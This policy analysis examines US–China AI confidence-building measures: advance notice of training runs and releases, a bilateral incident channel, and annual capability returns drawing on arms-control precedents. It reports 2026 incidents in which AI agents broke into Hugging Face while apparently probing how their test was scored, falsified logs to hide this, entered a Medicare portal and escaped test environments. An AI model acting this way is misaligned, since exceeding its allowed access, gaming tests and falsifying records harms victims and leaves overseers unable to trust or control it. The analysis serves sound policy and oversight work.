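| Start of a large training run | Before training began, well before August | That an American developer was building a very large model |
| Capability threshold crossed | 7 August or 1 September, depending on the wording | Almost nothing beyond OpenAI's public posts |
| First internal deployment | Some weeks before 3 September | That a company was using a model nobody outside could buy |
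| Public release | 20 August with 14 days' notice, or 2 September with one day's | The release date |
| Largely automated research | No clear date | Probably nothing |
| Data centre in service | When the site opened, probably long before | The size of the site, with no link to Astra |

The wording of a capability rule would have changed the length of notice by 25 days. A rule that applied as soon as a company could not rule out a capability would have given almost four weeks' notice of the release, compared with two days for a rule that applied only after confirmation. The earlier trigger would also produce false alarms. OpenAI's own posts differ slightly on the date, which would matter under a 24-hour deadline. The 7 August post says the company reached its conclusion "last night", while the 18 August post dates it to 7 August.

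A Chinese official would have learned very little from either notice, because OpenAI published its findings. An official notice would have shown that the American government endorsed the claim, and it could have disclosed whether American agencies had access to the model. A capability rule would help more with a developer that keeps its test results secret.

The other rules could have given a rival new information. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* says the company rolled the model out to its own staff "weeks before launch" but gives no exact date. On 7 August the company paused some internal activities involving Astra, so people there were already using it in some form. A notice of internal deployment might therefore have come before the cyber finding, but it would not have mentioned hacking.

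OpenAI's August and September posts also don't mention the start of training. Astra very probably passed the European threshold, since GPT-4 had already done so in 2023. If OpenAI followed the AI Act, Commission officials would have known about a model above the threshold before the public heard the name Astra, but not that it would be unusually good at hacking.

A notice of release would have been hard to get right. Under a 14-day rule, OpenAI would have had to name a date by 20 August, 12 days before it confirmed the Critical level. Two days before that deadline, OpenAI said a significant amount of its Astra work was still on hold while it improved security. The four-day window in the 1988 agreement suggests a solution. The company could name a release period, then give a day's notice of the exact date.

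OpenAI also changed its training plans after the Hugging Face attack, holding back a large run for future versions of Astra. It restarted the run on 28 August and told the public on 1 September. A rule that covered further training of an existing model would have required notice before the restart, so a rival would have learned of the restart at least four days earlier. The rule would also have needed a way to handle a delay of several weeks, far longer than the four days the 1988 agreement allows.

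### Espionage, racing and split runs

Governments that keep military secrets will worry that advance notice helps spies. Alberque and colleagues think this may be one reason China has avoided a launch notification agreement with the United States, since American intelligence would learn when to watch. Hackers could likewise learn from notice of a training run when valuable weights would soon exist. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company's security was likely to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a state. OpenAI has since added encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's weights, but other companies may not have done the same.

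Leaving the company and the site out of the notice would help less than it seems, because Belfield counts only five to ten companies that governments would need to watch. But for the same reason, spies would learn little from the notice about where to look. They presumably watch those companies all year, so the notice would mainly help them with timing, and giving only a month-long window would reduce that help.

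China and Russia reached another compromise in their 2009 agreement on missile launches, which lets each side leave two launches a year unannounced. Such an exemption would not work for AI. If a leading company does only one or two of its largest training runs a year, it could leave unannounced exactly the runs that a rival most wants to know about.

A more serious objection is that advance notice could speed up the race. A missile notice explains a launch that the other side would see anyway, and the explanation is usually innocent. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), both sides launched these missiles from time to time for testing, for training and to keep them reliable. Notice of an AI training run would often tell a rival about something it would otherwise have missed. If the notice announced a run ten times larger than any before it, the rival might respond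 with an even larger one.

Governments could reduce this danger by setting the threshold low enough for each side to send several notices a year. Most would be routine, as notices of missile tests are, and officials would get used to them. A rival might also be relieved to hear that a run was smaller than it had feared. But as long as both countries were racing for a decisive lead, a notice of a record-breaking run would be alarming at any threshold.

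Developers could also split a training run to stay below the threshold, as Russia did with its exercises. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a company could train a model in three stages of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each and call each stage a separate run. Governments could instead add up all the training behind a model, as the European Commission does when it counts later fine-tuning. The third stage would then require a notice because it would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. But the model would already be two-thirds trained before that stage began, so developers would also need to report when they foresee passing the threshold, as European rules require.

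A rule that counts a model's training stages together works only if the rival believes the developer's account of which stages belong to which model. Power meters could expose some undeclared training, but only at sites where the host allows them. Elsewhere, a state could claim that its training was below the threshold, as Russia did about its military activity in January 2022, and its neighbours would have no visible evidence like a troop build-up to dispute the claim.

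## Warning another state about AI incidents

A government cannot give advance notice of an accident. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign network without orders, the developer's government can only tell the other state quickly, before officials there conclude that they are under attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a standing line between governments for warnings about serious AI accidents, misuse or unauthorised agent actions. Governments have built similar arrangements for nuclear crises, reactor accidents and hacking.

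### Hotlines and accident notices

Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Eight months later, in June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. It was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, so each leader could write in his own language and the other side could translate carefully. The two governments reserved it for emergencies but did not define an emergency. Either leader could start an exchange and write whatever he liked, and each government promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Operators sent test messages every hour.

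In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that aircraft from an American carrier were on their way to investigate. Soviet ships in the area could see the aircraft, and without the message their commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

The hotline left each leader to decide when to write. The 1971 agreement that introduced notice of some missile launches also requires each side to tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war.

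Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The explosion happened early on 26 April, but the Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The convention requires a state to give notice if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material could reach another country and endanger people there. This applies even if a private company under the state's jurisdiction runs the facility.

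The state must tell the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), what happened, when and where. It must also share what it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather that will carry it and the protective steps it has taken. It has to update this information and answer questions promptly. Every member names a 24-hour contact point.

The closest precedents for software are lists of people to call. The OSCE states agreed on 11 voluntary measures against cyber conflict in December 2013 and extended the list to 16 in March 2016. States name contact points, and a government worried about an incident can ask another for consultations. The 2016 additions include protected lines for such talks. Most of the 57 states have named a contact point, and the OSCE checks whether they answer. The UN opened a global directory in May 2024 where each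 state can list a diplomatic and a technical contact. More than 100 states have joined.

There is little public evidence that states have used either network in a real emergency, though governments rarely publish such exchanges. The OSCE contacts did not stop Russia from attacking Ukrainian computer systems around the time of its 2022 invasion. The United States and Russia also set up their own cyber link in 2013. It is best known for carrying an accusation in October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Moscow not to interfere in the American election.

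### From the first proposal to Shenzhen

The idea of an AI channel between Washington and Beijing dates from at least 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about one at the Woodside summit, but the Geneva talks did not produce it. Officials explored the idea again before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. A senior American official said then that nobody had yet settled what the channel would look like or how formal it would be.

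On 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

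Bessent told Axios he thought China had become more interested because its officials had not realised how powerful their own open-weight models were, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*.

Trump took a different position in public. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement that day that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. The ministry evidently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva.

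Late on the evening of 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on the summit's results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the American and Chinese governments had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The summit had at first seemed to produce little on AI, and *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that it had ended without a formal AI agreement.

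The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry described the same two results but called them a dialogue and a channel on AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The difference is probably only in wording, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But an official could later argue that an ordinary AI agent was not super-intelligent enough to require a warning.

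CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This suggests they see the AI channel as separate from the lines between their armed forces.

The Straits Times paraphrased Bessent as saying on 10 November that the two sides "had agreed to establish" a direct channel for serious incidents, so the channel was apparently not yet working. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

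Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough, although the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement included the two leaders' understanding that humans should take part in military decisions.

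Bessent described the understanding in a television interview on 20 November. He also called for American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Neither these accounts of Shenzhen nor Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" mentions a list of incidents, a contact office or an opening date for the channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

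### What the governments have not defined

The nuclear accident convention shows how much the announcement left out.

| Question | Nuclear accident convention | US–China channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| What requires a warning? | A release of radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety abroad | An "SI" or "AI" incident, with no definition |
| Who answers? | A named contact point, available around the clock | Not announced |
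| Does it cover companies? | Yes, those under the state's jurisdiction or control | Not announced |
| What must the warning contain? | Time, place, cause, size of the release, weather and protective steps | Not announced |
| What happens next? | Updates and prompt answers to questions | Not announced |

When the agreement came out, Berkowitz pointed out that it did not define what would trigger a warning. The fund manager Stephen Wu, quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

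Bessent and He negotiated the channel, but they would not be the obvious people to run it. Both are economic officials who don't usually deal with hacked networks. The White House's cyber director might be a better choice, but KJZZ reports that Trump had replaced the person in that job because of growing technology outages by the time he announced the guardrails.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expects this to require dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators.

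The governments also have to decide what the country that caused an incident owes the victim after the first warning. It might have to stop the AI agent, hand over records or help with repairs. For nuclear accidents, governments adopted separate conventions on notification and assistance on the same day in 1986.

Help may matter as much with AI. When agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, the company's staff tried to use closed American models for defense. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the models' safeguards blocked these attempts. The staff used an open model from China instead.

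### What would count as an incident

Three specialists interviewed by VOA differ on which AI incidents would prompt a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should be reported quickly to both leaders.

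Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply, because investigators can often establish that an agent entered a system without permission. But it could produce too many warnings. If one country's agents visited 10 million pages in the other country each day, and one visit in a million got past an access control, the trigger would require ten warnings a day, and officials might stop reading them carefully.

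Chan's threshold would limit the number of warnings, but it would miss some of the most alarming cases. An agent that quietly enters a power grid's control system and changes nothing has done no serious harm, but to the grid's operators the intrusion would look like spying in preparation for war. A warning is most useful at this stage, before anything has broken or anyone has retaliated.

Sisson's definition covers laboratory accidents even if they have no effect abroad. Reporting those would teach the other government about safety problems, but it would also reveal what unreleased models can do. Her definition also includes deliberate attacks. That makes sense for attacks by criminals and terrorists, which both governments may want to stop, but no government would use the line to report an attack it had ordered.

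The incidents of 2026 show how much the choice matters. The table assumes in each case that the victim had been in China.

| Incident | Triolo's trigger | Chan's threshold | Sisson's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Not clearly | Yes |
| OpenAI agent gets into an Australian Medicare portal | Yes | Not clearly | Depends on what the agent was doing |
| Breaches during tests, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and Google | Yes | Only if the damage was serious | Yes |

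A trigger based on the target would avoid some of these problems. Governments could promise an immediate warning if an agent enters a government network, a hospital or a power system in the other country, even if it does no damage. They could report lesser intrusions in a monthly summary.

### How the channel would have handled the 2026 cases

Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI learned of its agents' probable role only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

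If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, a direct line to Washington would have been of little use for most of those nine days. American officials could in good faith have denied any involvement. A week later they would have had to admit that the agents came from an American company, and the denial would have looked like a lie. They would have been safer telling Beijing at the start that, as far as they knew, no American agency had ordered the attack, and that they were asking the companies to check.

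Notice took much longer in the Australian case. It came on 10 September 2026, 84 days after the 18 June access to the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By comparison, the Soviet government took less than three days to say anything about Chernobyl.

A hotline could have shortened only the time between the American government learning of the incident and telling Australia. It could not have helped OpenAI notice what its agent had done, or made the company tell the American government. For example, a hotline could have saved up to 79 days if the company had discovered the access on day 5 and reported it at once, but at most four if it had discovered the access on day 80.

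The United States and Australia are close allies whose officials can call each other at any time, so the lack of a hotline can't explain the 84-day delay. Better monitoring by AI companies and a duty to report incidents to their government would probably have saved more time than a hotline. The same would be true between the United States and China, even with a good hotline.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches that happened during tests. A company that runs a test has the instructions it gave the model and knows when the test began, so it should be able to explain such a breach fairly quickly. But it first has to notice that the model has acted outside the test environment, and if staff look only at the final score, the victim may again be the first to discover the breach.

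### How an AI incident differs from a reactor accident

Other states can detect a reactor accident from the radiation it releases. In April 1986, Swedish scientists could tell from the mix of radioactive substances that the fallout came from a damaged reactor, and from the winds that it came from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government could delay its announcement but could not keep the accident secret.

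An AI agent might copy files from a server without anyone noticing. Even if the victim finds the intrusion, it may be able to trace the traffic only to rented computers in a third country. A government that expects nobody to find out where the agent came from has much less reason to send an embarrassing warning.

The reactor's location also determines which state must give notice. An AI agent, by contrast, might run on servers in Ireland for a customer in Brazil, use a model from an American company and break into a network in China. Ireland, Brazil and the United States could each wait for another to warn China. The simplest rule would make the developer's government responsible for giving notice whenever the company runs the model itself, since the company can check its records and shut the agent down. Open-weight models need a different rule, because their developers don't see how people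 use them.

An AI warning would also contain more sensitive information. A neighbour can use wind directions and radiation levels to decide when to keep children indoors, and these are of little use to an enemy. An AI warning would show that an American model can get past certain defences. If the agent exploited a flaw in software that both countries use, the warning could also help Chinese intelligence break into American systems before anyone had fixed the flaw.

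Governments could limit this risk by sending only what the victim needs to protect itself. The first message might give the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses and accounts the agent used, the data it took, and whether the agent is still running. The message need not describe the model's training or include its full instructions.

The hardest problem is that an accident can look like an attack. An AI agent that breaks into a ministry by accident takes much the same steps as a spy would, whereas a reactor meltdown in Ukraine does not resemble a Soviet attack on Sweden. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, calls a hotline "a step in the right direction" but says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that agents in its sensitive infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. The 1971 agreement on accidental and unauthorised nuclear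 incidents is therefore a closer model than the accident convention, since its drafters also worried that one side would mistake an accident for war.

### Whether anyone would believe a warning

A warning is more believable if it comes before the victim has noticed the intrusion. A government that had ordered the intrusion would want to keep it secret, so it would rarely report it first. Once the victim complains, the government has a reason to blame a runaway AI agent, whether or not that is what happened.

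Suppose Chinese officials initially think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Perhaps 80% of governments that knew an agent had escaped would send a warning before the victim noticed, compared with 5% of governments that had ordered the intrusion. Such a warning should raise the officials' estimate that it was an accident from 50% to 94%. After the victim complained, perhaps 95% of innocent governments and 90% of guilty ones would say that an agent had acted alone, so that statement would raise the estimate only to 51%.

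These percentages are invented, but the two cases would still differ with other plausible numbers. That difference gives governments a strong reason to detect incidents early. A dishonest government could exploit the effect by reporting a small intrusion to distract from a bigger one, so the victim would have to search the rest of its network anyway.

A warning is also more believable if the victim can check it. Chinese technicians could look for the listed addresses in their own records and see whether the traffic stopped when the Americans had promised it would. This would show that the Americans knew about the agent and could control it, but it would not rule out that someone in the American government had sent it.

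An agent's instructions and reasoning could help answer that question. METR examined the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how their test was scored. A spy would be unlikely to have that motive, which supports the view that nobody ordered the attack. But METR published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended, and a government that feared a military attack would not wait that long.

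The records may also be unreliable. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part in the attack and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Chinese officials would already worry that an American company had edited its logs to protect its government, and now they would also have to consider whether the agents had falsified them. Records from the victim and from the firms that carried the traffic would be more convincing, because neither the company nor its agents control all of them.

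A line between the two governments is also of no use if one of them chooses not to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but says how long it lasts will depend on how well the governments protect sensitive information.

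### The case for a thin channel

Because so much about the channel is undefined, a sceptic could say it was created mainly for show at a summit. It might even do harm if officials relied on it and neglected their own defences, or assumed that nothing had happened because they had received no warning.

The 1963 hotline was just as vague about its purpose. Its founders defined no incidents and required no warnings, yet it was ready when Johnson needed it four years later. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, but an American president may not know what a company's AI agents are doing, which limits how early a warning can come. Once the president knows, a tested line still saves time in finding the right person in Beijing.

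States could also use the channel to ask questions. The victim may know about an attack before anyone else does, as the Hugging Face case shows. Chinese officials could send the time of an intrusion and a list of addresses and ask whether an American company recognised them. The American contact office could pass the question to the handful of companies with the most capable agents and promise a first answer within a day. The Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity is similar and requires a reply within 48 hours.

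A more ambitious agreement is unlikely for now. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thought dialogue could help both sides understand the risks and serve as a CBM. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought a conversation about risks was the most realistic goal. Chan told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks.

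Roytburg recounts that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a much broader plan to the Security Council. States would begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. The United States and China have begun with the alerts instead. This order is reasonable between rivals, because a state warned of an intrusion can search its own network without first sending inspectors abroad.

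A thin channel would also be cheap to build. Each government would need an office staffed around the clock by a few diplomats and technicians, and a list of people at the leading AI companies whom they could reach at any hour. The two offices could exchange test messages every day and rehearse an incident several times a year. One exercise could replay the Hugging Face attack with a Chinese ministry as the victim. The American team would get no information from OpenAI until the ninth day.

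## Annual information exchanges when capability changes within months

In an annual information exchange, governments report on a fixed date whether or not anything has happened, while they send advance notices and incident warnings only about particular events. The regular reports help officials learn what is normal in other countries. Under the Vienna Document, governments exchange information about armed forces in Europe every December. The yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention are a closer comparison for AI, because they cover laboratories and research, much of it civilian, in a field that has changed enormously since governments designed the forms.

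### The biological returns

The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about one another's work. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) recounts how experts from 39 states met the following spring to work out the details. Members expanded the exchange in 1991. In 2011 they made small changes and dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists. Six forms remain, which the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* lists:

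- Form A: research laboratories and biological defence programmes
- Form B: unusual outbreaks of disease
- Form C: encouragement of publication and use of research
- Form E: laws and regulations
- Form F: past offensive and defensive programmes
- Form G: vaccine factories

Returns are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. A state can tick "Nothing new to declare" on the cover sheet for any form whose contents have not changed. The support unit accepts late returns because it considers them much better than none.

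More than half the members sent returns for the first time in 2021, after decades of lower participation, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024). Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told a meeting in August 2025 that the unit had received a record 113 returns in 2024, from about 60% of members. He also said that the number of states that had never sent one had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025, automatic transcript). Feakes credited much of the increase to training and other outreach, and warned that the progress could be reversed without the voluntary donations this work depends on.

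Many returns are late. In 2025, 67 states met the April deadline, up from 39 in 2020, and another 35 had sent theirs by mid-August.

Few officials regularly read other states' returns. In late 2024 the support unit surveyed about 60 of the national officials who prepare returns. Only 7% said they regularly looked at those of other states, while 59% said they hardly ever or never did. About 65% of states restrict their returns to other governments, so outside researchers can't read those returns. The support unit has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse the returns. Shearer and colleagues heard an estimate that human translation of all the returns would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the convention's annual budget. There is no formal process for asking a state about an entry that looks wrong.

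Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, most of them from national delegations. Several delegations said they start from the previous year's return and update it where necessary. This saves work and suits a laboratory that has not changed, but outdated entries can easily remain for years. Many interviewees also worried that states leave things out, sometimes deliberately. Some thought a government would probably report only what others could already find elsewhere.

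Some also complained that the forms had not kept up with the science. Floor space and staff numbers were more informative when dangerous research needed large facilities, but modern methods allow much of it to be done on a small scale. The forms may miss important work at laboratories below the highest containment level, as well as many of the companies and universities that have since entered the field. Vaccine factories reveal less about a country's priorities now that supply chains are global. Anyone can find scientific papers and outbreak reports online long before the April deadline.

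Changing the forms is slow and political. Russia wants to add to them military biological work that states carry out abroad. One interviewee was interested in such information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously because of Russia's apparent motives. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August 2026 delegates provisionally agreed the section on the returns in a larger package of reforms, but the agreement holds only if they accept the whole package by consensus. Their last session is scheduled for 7–11 December, ahead of a review conference in 2027. The chair warned that decisions that only started a new process might have to wait for the following conference, in 2032.

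An AI form would need revision much sooner. A form written in 2023 might well have covered only training compute and missed the later shift to post-training.

### Arms registers and the delay they can tolerate

Other exchanges have had similar trouble with participation. In the UN arms register, states voluntarily report imports, exports and holdings of seven categories of heavy weapons. At least 170 UN members have reported at least once, but only 72 did so in 2010. OSCE members have the best record, because they already collect comparable data for their own exchanges, such as the Global Exchange of Military Information, which covers their forces worldwide. Russia kept contributing to the Global Exchange after annexing Crimea in 2014.

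Members of the biological convention disagree about whether their returns are voluntary, and some want to make them mandatory. A legal duty might not help much. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to report their arms imports and exports by 31 May each year. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) shows that, nearly three months after the deadline, 61% of the 115 states that owed a report for 2025 had submitted one. The rate for the biological returns is about the same.

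States in the Global Exchange report each April on what they held on 1 January, so their data are also more than three months old when they arrive. The delay hardly matters for tanks. Even if a state's tank total fell as fast as Ukraine's declared total did in 2017, during wartime, a figure 15.5 months old would be wrong by only about 7%.

### How stale an AI return would be

A report becomes stale as the thing it describes changes. Suppose a model's capability, on some measure, doubles every T months. If the data in a report are *a* months old, then

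current capability ÷ reported capability = 2^(a/T)

The best-known measure that changes this quickly is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. METR estimated that it doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, but a later METR correction lowered recent models' scores by up to 20%.

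A government that filed an annual AI report on the Biological Weapons Convention's schedule would measure its country's best model on 31 December, submit the result on 15 April and replace that result a year later.

| Date | Age of the data | Understated by a factor of (T = 4 months) | Understated by a factor of (T = 7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The return arrives | 3.5 months | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Six months later | 9.5 months | 5.2 | 2.6 |
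| The next return replaces it | 15.5 months | 15 | 4.6 |

If the return gave a time horizon of one hour, the true figure just before the next return would be almost 15 hours at the faster rate and under five hours at the slower one. A late return would be less accurate when it arrived. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) mentions a biological return that arrived on 11 August. An AI return sent on that date would understate capability 3.5-fold if T were four months.

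To correct an old return for growth since then, a reader would need to know the doubling time. Assuming four months instead of seven makes the estimate three times as high by the time the next return replaces it. A worried government also wants to know whether its rival has moved ahead of the trend, and it can't learn that by extrapolating from last year's figure.

As long as capability is growing, an out-of-date return will understate it. A government that finds that a rival's model is five times as capable as the latest return stated may conclude that the rival lied, even if the figure was accurate when it was measured. Every capability figure would therefore need a measurement date.

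The factor of 15 depends on the measure, however. METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This measure therefore can't reliably show whether the best models' time horizons are still doubling at the earlier rate.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. An annual return would be about four points behind the best score when it arrived and 18 or 19 points behind when the next one replaced it. Epoch gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 167. The return could therefore be a full generation of models behind by the time it was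 replaced, even on a measure that rises steadily instead of doubling.

The events of 2026 show the same delay, even without using an index. A return filed on 15 April 2026 would have covered 2025, so the July attack on Hugging Face and the September release of Astra would go in the return due in April 2027, nine and seven months after they happened.

### What belongs in an annual return

Much of what governments might exchange about AI changes slowly enough for a yearly report. The annual forms under the Biological Weapons Convention already cover both slow-changing and fast-changing information. A declaration about a weapons programme that ended decades ago may never need changing, while news of an outbreak loses most of its value within weeks.

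| Possible content | How fast it ages | How to keep it current |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and the agencies responsible for AI | Over years | Annual return |
| Military doctrine on the use of AI | Usually over years | Annual return |
| Location and size of large data centres | Over months, as operators open new halls | Annual return, with updates for major sites |
| Contact points | Slowly, but one change makes the entry useless | Standing register |
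| Capability of the best models | Within months, often in jumps | Update when a defined event occurs |
| Safeguards on those models | Sometimes within days | Update after a major change |

Contact points are among the information that changes more slowly, but an outdated telephone number can do harm the day after somebody leaves. In the support unit's survey, 42% of the officials had worked on the biological returns for only one to two years, which suggests that the named contacts change often.

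Descriptions of safeguards go out of date fastest because a developer can change its safeguards without training a new model. For example, an annual description of OpenAI's controls would have become outdated when the company tightened security around Astra in August 2026. The annual return could still usefully list the agency that checks such controls and its powers.

### Shorter cycles, updates and registers

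One remedy is to report more often. Just before a new report arrives, the data in the last one are as old as the reporting cycle plus the time officials take to prepare a report. The table shows the largest understatement under different arrangements.

| Cycle | Preparation time | Largest factor (T = 4 months) | Largest factor (T = 7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 3.5 months | 15 | 4.6 |
| Annual | 1 month | 9.5 | 3.6 |
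| Quarterly | 3.5 months | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Quarterly | 1 month | 2 | 1.5 |
| Monthly | 1 month | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Moving to quarterly reports would help more than cutting the preparation time. To keep the error below a factor of two, the time between reports plus the preparation time must be shorter than the time capability takes to double. If capability doubles every four months, a quarterly report that takes a month to prepare is right at that limit.

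However, fresher data would also be more useful to a rival's intelligence service. Russia objected even to the Vienna Document's annual data for this reason. Some governments may be willing to exchange capability figures because the figures are old.

A fixed reporting schedule also fits AI poorly because developers release models at irregular intervals. A state could file a quarterly report on Monday and see one of its companies announce a much better model on Tuesday. Event-triggered updates avoid this problem if governments have agreed on a usable trigger, such as a public release.

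The drawback is that if a state has sent no update for eight months, others can't tell whether nothing has changed or its officials forgot to report. Reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that this is a real problem. Members must file an initial report on how they implement the treaty and report new measures "when appropriate". Nijs counts 94 initial reports since 2015 and only eight updates, one of them in the past year. Some of the states that sent no update may have had nothing to add, but readers can't tell which.

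A standing register is a page that each state keeps current and others can consult at any time. The UN's directory of cyber contacts is one example. The technology is simple, and since March 2024 the Biological Weapons Convention has had an online platform that can notify users when a state submits its return. But a register has the same weakness as event-triggered updates, because readers can't tell whether an entry dated 2024 is still correct or has been abandoned. States could fix this by confirming each entry every three months, which could be as simple as ticking a box.

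These remedies work best in combination. Every participating state could file an annual return on laws, doctrine and major sites, and keep its contacts in a register. States with frontier developers could also send a short update after each event they had agreed to report, and a quarterly message confirming that they had reported them all. A rival state that received the message "no reportable events since 1 July" would at least know that somebody had checked, and could hold the government accountable if the statement proved false.

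### The cost to small administrations

Even an annual return can take weeks to prepare. In the support unit's survey, a fifth of officials said they spent two weeks on one, and a third said they spent more. At two weeks per return, quarterly reporting would take eight weeks a year and monthly reporting 24. Later returns in the same year would probably take less time, but the official would still have to ask each ministry whether anything had changed. According to the United Nations transcript, many officials also lack legal authority to demand information from other parts of their government.

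The work often falls on the same few people. Shearer and colleagues found that small disarmament teams already write overlapping reports for several other bodies. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that, in the 2025 debate, Bhutan's delegation said the main obstacle to filing was a shortage of resources, not a lack of political will. In August 2026, some delegations to the biological talks had only one person available most of the time and could not follow all the parallel meetings.

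Longer forms can reduce what everyone learns if they lead some states to stop filing. If 100 states answer ten questions, readers get 1,000 answers. If adding five questions leads 40 of those states to drop out, the remaining 60 provide only 900, and the states that drop out may be the ones others know least about. For newcomers to the biological exchange, Japan has promoted an approach in which a state can file one form in its first year, such as the summary of its laws, and add others later (BWPP, 2023).

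For AI, the reporting burden could fall mainly on the countries with the most advanced capabilities. Most countries have no frontier developer and could tick "nothing to declare" for every question about leading models. The frequent updates would come mainly from the United States and China, which can afford the staff. Those governments could also reuse what their companies already publish, much as OSCE members reuse their data for the UN register.

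### The value of the routine

An exchange can be useful even if its data are old. To fill in a return under the Biological Weapons Convention, officials have to find out which laboratories exist and who is responsible for them. CBW Events notes that this brings together ministries that do not routinely discuss the convention. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that the work had helped them understand their own country's research and find gaps in its rules. A government that had to describe its AI sector every year would probably make similar discoveries, and so be better prepared when another state called about an incident.

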